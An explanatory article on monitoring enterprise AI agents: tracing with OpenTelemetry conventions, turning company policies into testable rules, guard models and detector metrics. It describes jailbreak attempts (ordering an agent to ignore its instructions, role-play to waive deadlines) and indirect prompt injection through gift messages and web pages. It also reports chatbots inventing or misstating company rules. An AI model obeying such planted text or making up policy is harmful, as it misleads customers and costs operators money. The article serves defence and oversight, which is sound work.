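# Detecting Policy Violations, Toxicity and Jailbreak Attempts in Enterprise AI Deployments Before They Reach Users

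## What an enterprise agent does and what can go wrong

Many companies now use language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, for work that once needed a clerk or a support representative. A model set up to carry out a task in several steps, reading documents and calling the company's software as it goes, is called an agent. Its replies can insult a customer or misstate a company rule. It can also pay out money that nobody owed or send a private document to a stranger. The company therefore has to record what the agent did in enough detail for a person to reconstruct it later, and it has to catch bad replies and actions in time to stop them. Automatic detectors do most of the catching, since no support team could read every message before it goes out.

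### One request, from question to reply

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent on its website. The agent can ask the retailer's systems to run three functions, called tools: look up order, issue refund and send email. It can also search one store of text, called a knowledge source, which contains the returns policy. The policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4471 leaks and asks for a refund.

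1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, receives the message and assembles the context, all the text the model will read. The context opens with the system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions on tone and rules). Descriptions of the three tools, any earlier turns of the conversation and the new message follow.
2. The harness searches the returns policy and adds the relevant passages to the context. Engineers call this retrieval.
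3. The model processes the context and produces a tool call, a request to run "look up order" with the argument 4471. The model cannot run anything itself. The harness does that, and adds the result to the context: one kettle, $60, delivered 12 days ago.
4. The model runs again on the longer context and produces a call to refund $60. The harness executes it, and the money moves.
5. A further model call produces a request to email a confirmation, and the harness sends it.
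6. The model generates the reply, and the harness shows it to the customer.

Answering one question took four model calls and three tool calls, but the customer sees only the final reply. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the same loop, in which software acts on the model's output and then feeds the result back as new context.

A real shop would also check who is asking. In the retail task of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a standard test for agents that use business tools, the agent must verify a customer number and PIN before it looks up the order, and the order must meet an eligibility rule before the agent processes the return. If the PIN is wrong or the order has not been delivered, the agent should refuse and leave the records unchanged. To pass, a run must have the right tools, arguments, order of steps, reply and final state of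 the records, wherever the task specifies them, and must include no forbidden action. A run that refunds the wrong order fails even if its closing message is polite and accurate.

Now change one fact. If the harness gets back "delivered 41 days ago", the correct path ends after the lookup, with a courteous refusal.

### Four kinds of problem

Toxicity is abusive, hateful, threatening or sexually degrading language. A reply that calls the customer an idiot for breaking the kettle is clearly toxic. A reply that says people from the customer's country usually send things back dirty is hateful even though it contains no swear words. Customers write toxic text too, but the retailer needs to use some judgement in responding to it, because a customer who swears about a leaking kettle is usually just upset about a faulty product.

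A jailbreak attempt is a message that a user writes to make the model break its operator's rules. The user might bluntly order the agent to ignore its instructions and refund everything on the account, or more subtly propose a role-play for staff training in which the agent plays a manager who can waive any deadline. Both count as attempts whether or not they work, so the retailer may record hundreds in a month without any loss.

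In a prompt injection attack, the malicious text is in material the agent reads while doing its job, and the user may be innocent. If the retailer lets shoppers attach a gift message to an order, "look up order" returns that message and the harness puts it in the context. An attacker could use the message to instruct any AI system that reads it to email the customer's address to an outsider. A message written to look like a warehouse note that refunds on this order are already approved would be harder to spot. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. NIST calls the attack described here *indirect* prompt injection, because it also uses "prompt injection" for attacks that the user types in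 directly.

A policy violation is a reply or action that breaks one of the company's rules, whether or not anyone outside the company would object. Refunding the kettle seven months after delivery is a clear case. A less obvious one is a friendly reply that gives the customer 90 days to return the kettle when the retailer allows only 30. Nobody has attacked the agent, the reply is polite, and the same words would be correct at a shop with a 90-day policy. A detector therefore cannot find the error unless it has the retailer's policy.

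This last kind has already cost a company money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a traveller had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot's reply invited a claim within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot produced. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, reasoning that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for its website.

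An agent can also make up a rule entirely. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, a maker of coding software, invented a one-device limit on subscriptions, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, and a co-founder had to disown the rule publicly.

An agent's tool call can violate policy without any sign of it in the wording of the reply. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), an analysis of agents on a simulated retail desk, describes one that tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed. The shop's rules required the order's status to be "delivered", and it no longer was. The request was neither abusive nor unusual, so the violation could be detected only by checking the order's status against the rule.

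### Logs, metrics and traces

Engineers call a system observable when they can work out what is happening inside it from the data it emits. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for such data, divides it into logs, metrics and traces in its introductory *Observability primer*.

A log is a timestamped message, such as one recording that "look up order" ran at 14:02:07. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as replies per hour or the share of calls that ended in an error. A trace is the ordered record of everything done to serve one request. It consists of spans, one for each timed step, and each span has attributes that give extra details about the step. The kettle request would produce one span for the whole job and eight beneath it: one retrieval, four model calls and three tool calls. A second question from the customer would start a second trace in the same session.

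Red Hat, which sells software for running agents, tells of an agent at an unnamed company that opened 43 duplicate support tickets overnight. Each call succeeded but the response timed out, so the agent tried again. In a log, this could look like 43 successful calls on a busy night. A trace links all the calls to a single request, which makes the loop obvious.

Most companies' existing dashboards mainly track metrics such as uptime, response time and error rate. These work well for software that fails with an error code. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such software with agents, which often depart from the intended behaviour without producing any error signal. The 90-day reply, for example, arrives in two seconds, every call returns a success code, and the error rate for the hour is zero. The problem is older than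 AI. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them. Agents are harder to test because they can produce any sentence, while a shopping cart has a limited number of ways to go wrong and an engineer can write a test for most of them.

*Observability for AI Systems* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a higher-stakes scenario. An email agent needs some facts from the internet, so it hands the search to a second agent that does research. One page the second agent opens has an attacker's commands hidden in its text, and these go back to the email agent with the rest of the findings. The email agent trusts what it receives and forwards sensitive documents to people who should not have them. Every health metric looks normal throughout, because the page loads, the handover works and the email goes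 out. The failure is at the boundary between outside content and trusted context, which no standard metric measures. Microsoft recommends recording which pieces of text entered the context at each step, where each came from and how far that source is trusted. It also recommends using one stable identifier for the whole conversation, because some attacks are spread over many turns that look harmless individually.

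The scenario is hypothetical, but there is field evidence that automated checks can pass while a system fails. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 silent failures over about eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. In one, a logging bug saved an error page in place of news items, and the model turned it into a confident industry analysis of a platform crisis that had never happened. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks kept passing through most of the incidents. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, which had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. This is one system, described by its owner, and Wu selected the incidents because they were silent, so the 70% figure can't be generalized to all agent failures. It does suggest that when no automated check examines the content, silent failures come to light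 mostly when someone reads the output.

### Recording a failure and stopping one

Observability lets a company see what happened. A trace of the kettle conversation would record the 90-day reply, but the customer would still have seen it. Stopping the reply requires a guardrail, which is a check plus an action taken when the check finds a problem, such as blocking the text or holding a refund for human review.

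An inline check must finish before the harness shows the reply or executes the action. An after-the-fact check runs on stored records and can raise an alert, but only once the step it examines has taken effect. In the Air Canada case, a representative wrote in February 2023 that the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The conversation had taken place three months earlier, and the traveller had already bought both tickets.

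Inline checks make users wait longer. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's production system, which checks each request before the agent starts and each response before the user sees it. Neither check can run in parallel with the agent, so both add to the user's wait. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) checks only once, just before the reply goes out, because checking after every tool call would add up to a noticeable delay. That one check covers the tool calls and their results as well as the reply. For the retailer, it would catch the 90-day sentence but would come too late to stop a wrongful refund, which the harness would already have paid. Tool calls that move money or send email need a check before they run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this kind of check, which decides whether a proposed tool call may proceed.

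Even a timely warning may not prevent an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports tests in which a tool returned a wrong number in a well-formed result with a success code. Agents with no protection gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Attaching a warning to the suspect result barely helped, although many agents mentioned the warning in their answers. When the harness withheld the number, wrong answers fell to 1.7%. However, with a quarter of results faulty, the protected agent answered only 67% of its tasks. Wrong numbers are not policy violations, but an agent could easily ignore a warning that a refund looks out of policy if it is still free to issue the refund.

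### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors give each item a score, and the company picks a threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. To find out how good the flags are, people have to label a sample by hand and compare. Suppose the retailer's staff read 1,000 replies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
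| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of real violations that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%, so roughly one flag in three wastes someone's time or blocks a harmless reply. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 missed violations but also flag some of the 855 harmless replies that the detector now passes.

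Overall accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is the figure that most easily misleads. Pal and colleagues compared their guardrail with a general-purpose one that had an accuracy of 85.7% but caught only 57.3% of the requests outside the agent's job.

Pathak and colleagues report much better figures for a detector trained on traces from a stock-market assistant. It missed 13 of 438 anomalous traces (97.03% recall) and raised one false alarm (99.77% precision). Many of the anomalies were easy to detect, though, because the labels counted any trace in which an agent or tool ran more than once as anomalous, and loops and errors of that sort inflate the step counts on which the detector mainly relied. The hard cases were short runs that had taken the wrong path but looked much like normal ones. About 62% of the test traces were anomalous, and precision would be lower for a retailer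 whose agents rarely commit violations.

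## Turning company rules into checks that can be run

Measuring recall and precision requires first deciding which replies break policy, and company policies rarely make that easy. The retailer's handbook might require staff to get approval for large refunds and avoid giving legal advice, but two employees who accept both rules could still disagree about whether a particular reply breaks them. Before the retailer chooses a detector, it has to rewrite the handbook as rules that two people would apply in the same way.

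### From a handbook to single rules

The first step is to collect the rules. Some are in the published returns policy and the staff handbook. Others may exist only in the agent's system prompt, or in a manager's email about refund limits. If two of these documents conflict, someone with authority has to choose between them before anyone turns the rules into checks.

The next step is to split the text into rules with one requirement each. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, produced 2,195 such rules for agents that operate websites, and discarded any that were too broad or impossible to verify. One rule they kept forbids clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. General language models judge compliance best when they check one rule at a time, so Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, had a model label thousands of conversations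 this way.

Splitting can lose or distort a requirement. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates written policies into a logic language and checks for both problems. It numbers every requirement in the source, which makes a requirement with no matching rule easy to spot. To find distortions, it has a model that has not seen the source describe each formal rule in plain words, then compares the description with the source. The retailer could check for distortions by hand. A colleague who has never read the returns policy would explain what a rule forbids, and the rule's author would check the explanation.

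Each rule also needs a note of the evidence needed to judge it. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) record this evidence alongside the rule's scope, conditions and exceptions. Checking a reply against the 30-day rule requires the delivery date and the date of the return request as well as the reply itself. Writing the note often reveals that a rule cannot be checked yet. If no system records a manager's approval, nobody can tell later whether a $250 refund had one.

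The next step is to add examples of allowed and prohibited replies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a guard model described below, recommends four to six short examples of borderline cases. Under the ban on legal advice, a reply could direct the customer to the consumer authority's website but could not assure them that they would win in small-claims court. The guide also warns against words like "generally" and "usually". It recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

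### Checking that two people agree

Two people now label the same sample without conferring. Suppose they apply the legal-advice rule to 100 replies:

| | B: violation | B: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: allowed | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 replies, but some of that agreement is luck, since both call most replies allowed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

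kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If A and B had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said "violation" 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time and "allowed" 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, so they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes 0.64, on a version of kappa for several labellers, as substantial agreement, and the retailer's rule falls a little short of that.

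Kappa misleads when violations are rare. If A and B each flag three of 100 replies and overlap on only one, they agree on 96, yet kappa is 0.31. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* omits kappa for this reason where labellers accepted 97% of items. The retailer should therefore fill this sample with likely violations and borderline cases rather than draw it at random from a month of mostly harmless replies.

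The 15 disagreements are more useful than the score. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates labellers who misunderstood the task from those who found a gap in the policy. Some labellers rated the whole conversation instead of only the model's response, which clearer instructions would fix. Others disagreed over whether deflecting a harmful request was good enough, which the policy hadn't specified. At the retailer, a labeller who flags a reply because the *customer* asked for legal advice has misread the task. But if a labeller isn't sure whether quoting a consumer law counts as advice, the rule is unclear and the retailer should rewrite it.

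Rewriting a rule can accidentally change its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* has a checklist for catching this, which includes whether "must" has weakened to "should" and whether the rule still covers the same behaviour, allows the same exceptions and requires the same party to justify itself. After the rewrite, the two people label a fresh sample.

Hoover and colleagues needed four rounds, with 40 examples in each, before people agreed with their automatic labels 90% of the time. They could discard ambiguous policies along the way, which a retailer usually cannot do. Some disagreement tends to remain anyway. People who re-labelled 287 cases from Wen and colleagues' benchmark matched the existing labels 89.8% of the time, and most of the mismatches came from ambiguous policies or from actions that took specialist knowledge to interpret.

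### Three kinds of rule

Rules that depend on recorded facts, such as an amount or a date, belong in ordinary code. Others forbid something that means much the same at every company, such as hate speech, and a guard model (a model trained to label text as allowed or not allowed) may already cover it. What remains needs judgement about meaning and context. Here are six of the retailer's rules after conversion:

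| Handbook | Testable rule | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns within 30 days | No refund if delivery was more than 30 days before the return request | Delivery date, request date | Code |
| Large refunds need approval | No refund that takes an order's total refunds above $200 without a recorded approval | Refund amount, earlier refunds, approval record | Code |
| Protect customer data | Order emails go only to the address on the customer's account | Recipient, account record | Code |
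| Treat people with respect | No hateful or abusive language about a person or group | Reply, and the message it answers | Guard model, fixed category |
| No legal advice | No assessment of this customer's own legal rights or chances; pointing to official guidance is allowed | Reply, conversation so far | Judgement |
| Be accurate about returns | Any period, fee or exception in the reply matches the policy in force | Reply, current policy text | Judgement, partly code |

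The second rule counts total refunds because an agent could otherwise pay $150 twice on the same order. Wen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a shopping agent adds items that are each acceptable but together exceed a $200 budget.

A model and code can split the work of checking the last rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing documents, has a language model answer narrow true-or-false questions about a passage and then applies a formal rule to the answers. For the 90-day reply, the questions would be whether it states a return period and whether that period is 30 days. The system also tests each rule on a passage that should trigger it, and repairs the rule if the passage doesn't. The retailer could easily run that test on all six rules.

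### Fixed categories and supplied policies

The retailer needs a model for the rules that code can't handle, but many models aren't given the rule they enforce. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers build a conventional classifier by labeling thousands of examples under a policy, then training a model to separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones. The classifier learns the policy only through those labels, so changing the policy means training again. Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, likewise comes with a fixed list of categories such as violence and self-harm.

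Other guards take the policy as an input on every call, along with the text to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 for anyone to download, generates its reasoning and then a verdict. DynaGuard, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, can produce a verdict with or without reasoning. PolicyGuard-4B, which Wen and colleagues trained and which is unrelated to the document-review system, takes a rule and a list of an agent's actions and returns only "violation" or "no violation". If the retailer extends its return period to 45 days over Christmas, it can edit one sentence of the policy without changing the model.

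A guard that accepts a policy may still not follow it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes how users can replace Llama Guard 4's categories with their own, but *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard-Gen accepts a policy and still keeps its built-in categories. Hoover and colleagues added a category called "Policy Violations" to Llama Guard 3 and tested it on DynaBench, their set of 543 conversations with custom rules. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1% on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, against 73.1% for the largest DynaGuard model. The gap was much smaller on six conventional safety tests, with scores of 72.1% against 81.1%.

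DynaGuard had an advantage on DynaBench because it was trained on the same kind of data, but results on the benchmark from Wen and colleagues support the same conclusion. Llama Guard 4 classified 42.4% of those cases correctly, almost exactly what a detector would score by flagging everything. PolicyGuard-4B scored 90.1%, matching the labels about as often as people did, and took 22.5 milliseconds per case. It was also trained on data from the benchmark it was tested on. A general model with 70 billion parameters was equally accurate without that training but took 305 milliseconds per case.

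### Where longer policies cause trouble

Real policies have exceptions, and those exceptions have conditions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle them, using 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The model has to list exactly the rules that the chatbot broke. The simplest level, L0, has about 16 independent rules per policy, roughly half of which are on the right topic but don't apply. L1 adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one, for about 29 rules in all. (At the retailer, an exception might waive the 30-day limit for faulty goods, and a condition might require a photo for expensive ones.) L2 uses the same sort of policy but with invented terms defined in the policy itself, so a model cannot rely on what it learned about safety in training.

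In June 2026 the researchers reported results for ten general models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also tested five guards that accept a policy: gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, DynaGuard-8B, FlexGuard and ShieldLM. Of the guards, only gpt-oss-safeguard could output a list of broken rules, so the other three judged one rule at a time. The table shows how often the full list was exactly right.

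| | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

This standard is harsh because the average conversation breaks about six rules, and a guard that finds five gets no credit even though it would still have stopped the reply. When GPT-5.5's list of broken rules is compared with the correct list, 10% of the rules on either list appear on only one of them at L0, 15% at L1 and 31% at L2. Language models wrote the conversations and policies. The researchers did not test people on the task, so it is unknown how a compliance officer would score.

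The errors differ by level. At L0, models often matched keywords without checking who had said what. For example, GPT-5.5 could treat a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. At L1, models tended to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. At L2, GPT-5.5 sometimes reported a condition as a broken rule when the condition only determined whether another rule applied.

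The most useful result for the retailer is the jump from 2.0% to 42.3% when gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time. In that set-up, Zhang and colleagues had already gathered the parts of the policy relevant to each rule. A company does the same when it splits its policy into rules and writes the exceptions into each one. The drawback is that a policy with 29 rules needs 29 model calls.

OpenAI suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens (the word fragments that models process), though gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with about 10,000. OpenAI also reports that each additional policy in the prompt lowers accuracy slightly. In its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified a text correctly under every supplied policy only 46.3% of the time.

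### The cost of reasoning

Reasoning helps most when rules interact. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort improved its SafePyramid results by 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 at L2, on a score that gives partial credit for near misses, but made little difference at L0. But reasoning is slow. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) found that a small general model that writes out its reasoning took 8.4 seconds per item on average, while DynaGuard-4B, which gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, took 0.23 seconds.

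The fast verdicts may not be based on the policy, however. Li and colleagues took unsafe examples and deleted only the rule that each one broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in 36% of cases, against 82% for the small reasoning model. Shuffling the rules cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. The retailer can run both tests on any guard it is considering, since they need only a few labelled examples and a text editor.

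*LPG* introduced Latent Policy Guardrails in May 2026, a method that lets a model reason about a policy without writing the reasoning out. Normally a model turns its internal state into a token, reads that token back in and repeats this hundreds of times. The LPG model instead feeds its internal state straight back in as the next input. It does this for ten steps, using four to work out what the user wants and six to compare that with the policy. It then writes a short verdict that names the broken rule, such as "unsafe, policy 3". The model learns this from a teacher model that reasons in full sentences. Training pushes the student's internal state at the moment of the verdict towards the teacher's, and accuracy fell by nearly 20 points when this was left out. Training also requires the ten steps to hold enough information to reconstruct a summary of the teacher's reasoning.

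The resulting model, LPG, took 0.75 seconds per item, about an eleventh of the small reasoning model's time. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, it got 72.2% right, within a point of a version that wrote out its reasoning and took almost five times as long. Without latent steps, it got 68.1%. The speed gain is clearer than the gain in accuracy over other guards, because LPG's large lead was on a benchmark whose training data it had used. On the modified DynaBench, it scored only 0.4 points higher than DynaGuard-8B.

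### Choosing a guard for each rule

Supplied policies suit rules that change often or have few past examples, such as the retailer's rules on legal advice and the accuracy of statements about returns. A fixed category suits hate speech, because its meaning doesn't change when the retailer updates its returns policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow and expensive to run on everything.

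A fixed guard is also easier to test. The retailer can label one set of replies for hate speech and reuse it for as long as the model stays the same. With a supplied policy, every edit in effect creates a new detector, so the retailer has to rerun its labelled examples to check whether clarifying the rule on legal advice, for example, has also changed the verdicts on replies about returns.

The retailer cannot trust either kind's scores on unfamiliar input. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested public guards on agent traces and supplied policies. For every guard, the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 30 points on at least one type of input it had not trained on. A threshold that works for chat replies may therefore fail on a list of tool calls.

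Some products fall between the two kinds. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard with adjustable sensitivity and ready-made categories that a company can switch on or off for each request. The retailer could make it stricter for public chat than for an internal search tool without training anything, but would still need another check for the 90-day reply.

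## Recording the APIs, knowledge sources and workflows an agent uses

A checker needs evidence, such as a delivery date, a refund amount or the exact words of a reply, to tell whether the agent followed the retailer's six rules. The harness holds this evidence while it handles a request, but most of it is lost seconds later unless code called instrumentation records it. Without that record, whoever investigates a complaint has to guess.

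### From single steps to a whole session

When the harness is about to run a tool such as "issue refund", the instrumentation opens a span by recording the start time and generating a random identifier. It also copies in the trace identifier, which every step of the request shares, and the identifier of the parent span, which is the one already open. When the tool finishes, the instrumentation adds attributes and records the end time and whether the call succeeded. Finished spans go to a database in batches, often out of order, and software there uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the request as a tree.

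The refund service probably runs on a different machine. For its steps to appear in the same tree, the harness has to send the trace and span identifiers with the request, in a header format defined by the web standards body W3C. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring platform that uses these headers to link parent and child spans when several agents run as separate services. If one service drops the header, the trace splits in two, and the payment appears without the customer request that led to it.

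Some libraries patch the code that calls the model provider, so that every model call gets a span without changes to the retailer's own program. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, the library for OpenAI's software is the most mature of these, and community libraries cover Anthropic, AWS Bedrock and others. The retailer's own tools are less likely to be covered, because the harness runs them as ordinary code. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* encourages developers to instrument those calls by hand. A tool that nobody instrumented leaves no span, and an investigator could easily conclude that the agent never called it. The retailer can check for missing spans by comparing one day's refund spans with the refunds that the payment system lists for the agent's account.

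Instrumentation needs ongoing maintenance. OpenTelemetry's November 2026 post *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* explains that someone has to find where the code can attach to each agent framework, match the framework's operations to the standard names, test the output, and repair the instrumentation when the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

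Only a shared conversation identifier connects the traces of one session. Honeycomb, which sells a tool for viewing traces, requires that identifier on every span of a conversation. OpenTelemetry's April 2026 text lists it for model calls but not for retrievals or tool calls, so the retailer would have to copy it onto those spans. If the retailer's harness stores its own conversation history, it would also have to create the identifier, because ready-made instrumentation fills it in only when the framework or provider manages that history.

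Microsoft recommends that the linked records go back as far as the agent's memory. If the agent remembers customers from month to month, an instruction planted in October could cause a refund in November, and the records from November alone would not show the cause.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Two teams can record the same refund and still be unable to combine their data, because one labels the tool "function" and the other "api". Semantic conventions are agreed names that prevent this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model and agent spans, metrics and events, with separate conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Each span has an operation name. Model calls mostly use `chat`, and four other operations cover the rest of what an agent does:

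- `invoke_agent` covers one run of an agent. Its attributes include the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation identifier and, where it applies, the data source, as OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out.
- `retrieval` covers a search of a knowledge source. It has an identifier for the source, and can also hold the search text and a list of the documents found, each with a relevance score.
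- `execute_tool` covers one tool call. It has the tool's name, type and description and an identifier for the call, and can hold the arguments and the result.
- `invoke_workflow` covers a process that coordinates several agents, and has the workflow's name. OpenTelemetry added it in a later version of the document on agent spans.

Similar activity can be recorded under different names, so a narrow search of the records can miss some of it. How a set of cooperating agents is recorded depends on the framework. CrewAI has a distinct concept of a "crew", so its instrumentation should report a workflow. Google's ADK treats the coordinator as another agent, so OpenTelemetry specifies only `invoke_agent` spans for it, and a search for workflows would miss these agents. If an agent queries a document store through a tool, the step may be recorded as an `execute_tool` span of type "datastore", which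 a search limited to `retrieval` would miss.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also defines an event for detector verdicts, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which attaches to the span under evaluation. If the harness cannot supply the span's identifier, the event carries the identifier of the model's response. For the 90-day reply, the event might have the name "returns accuracy", a score of 0.94, the label "fail" and the explanation "states 90 days; the policy allows 30". The event includes a label because a score of 1 can mean "good" from one detector and "bad" from another. It has no field for the threshold, the detector's version or the action that followed, so the retailer would have to add those to learn later whether the customer saw the reply.

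All of these names can still change. OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for the generative AI conventions in May 2026 and moved the definitions there in version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, leaving a short notice, *Moved*, in place of the old text. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that on 21 August 2026 the new repository had the status "Development" and no official release, so 1.41 is the last numbered version that defined the names. A company adopting the conventions in December 2026 should check for a first release and, if there is none, record the exact revision it uses.

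Mixed versions are likely even within one company. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing instrumentation to keep using the names from version 1.36 or earlier until the user changes a setting. Two services that the retailer installed a year apart may therefore use different names for the same thing. Wang, who writes for an AI gateway vendor, advises companies to treat the names they emit as a versioned interface and to test them against the database that receives them.

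### One refund, span by span

Here is the kettle request from earlier as a trace, with invented timings. A single agent handled it, so there is no workflow span. The harness ran every step directly under the agent's span, so that span is the parent of the other eight.

| No. | Span | Parent | Default attributes | Opt-in attributes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoke_agent returns-assistant | none | Agent name and version, conversation c-2093 | System prompt, customer's message, final reply | 4.60 |
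| 2 | retrieval returns-policy | 1 | Data source "returns-policy" | Search text; passages P-7 (score 0.91) and P-12 (0.64) | 0.12 |
| 3 | chat support-model | 1 | Model, token counts | Full context; request to look up order 4471 | 0.90 |
| 4 | execute_tool look_up_order | 1 | Tool name, call identifier | Order 4471; kettle, $60, delivered 12 days ago | 0.08 |
| 5 | chat support-model | 1 | Model, token counts | Full context; request to refund $60 | 0.80 |
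| 6 | execute_tool issue_refund | 1 | Tool name, call identifier | Order 4471, $60; refund completed | 0.45 |
| 7 | chat support-model | 1 | Model, token counts | Full context; request to email the customer | 0.70 |
| 8 | execute_tool send_email | 1 | Tool name, call identifier | Recipient and text; email sent | 0.20 |
| 9 | chat support-model | 1 | Model, token counts | Full context; reply to the customer | 1.30 |

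OpenTelemetry makes messages, tool arguments, tool results, search text and retrieved documents opt-in, because they are often large and may be sensitive. With default settings, the retailer would know that "issue refund" ran for 0.45 seconds and succeeded, but not which order it refunded or for how much.

| Question | Default settings | With content | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent search the returns policy before it paid? | Yes | Yes | |
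| Which passage did it read? | No | Identifier and score | The wording at the time |
| Which order did it refund, and how much? | No | Yes | |
| Did the reply give the right return period? | No | Reply only | The policy in force that day |
| Under whose permission did the refund run? | No | No | Identity, limit and approval |
| Did an outsider write any of the text the model read? | No | Only by reading it all | Source and trust level |

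A reviewer with only the default attributes cannot check any of the retailer's six rules. Checking the 30-day rule requires the delivery date, which is in the result of span 4. The $200 rule and the rule on email addresses require tool arguments, and the other three require the reply. Inline checks can still work because they read the live text, not stored data. The retailer might also recover some facts from its business systems. For example, a reviewer can look up the $60 refund if the refund service saved the trace identifier with the payment, but the wording of the reply exists nowhere else.

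Even with all content switched on, a trace shows the order of events but not why the model chose them. Wang notes that these spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. An investigator who suspects that a gift message caused a refund could rerun the model on the recorded context with and without that message, several times each because the output varies. This requires the exact context and the name of the model that responded, which may differ from the one the harness requested. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, must also match. OpenTelemetry has attributes for all of these.

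### Adding sources, permissions and versions

The retailer has to fill in the last column of that table. Microsoft advises companies to log the source and trust level of each text, the arguments the agent passed to its tools and the permissions in force, so that investigators can tell whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's text.

For retrieved text, the record should identify the document, its version and whoever can edit it. An identifier such as P-7 is not enough, because if the retailer rewrites the passage in March, an investigator who opens P-7 in April sees text the model never received. Recording a hash of the passage exposes such changes with little computation. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from the text, and any change to the text produces a different one. Naik and colleagues hash each input and output to make later tampering evident. This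 protection depends on secure storage, because someone who can edit both the text and the hash can make them match.

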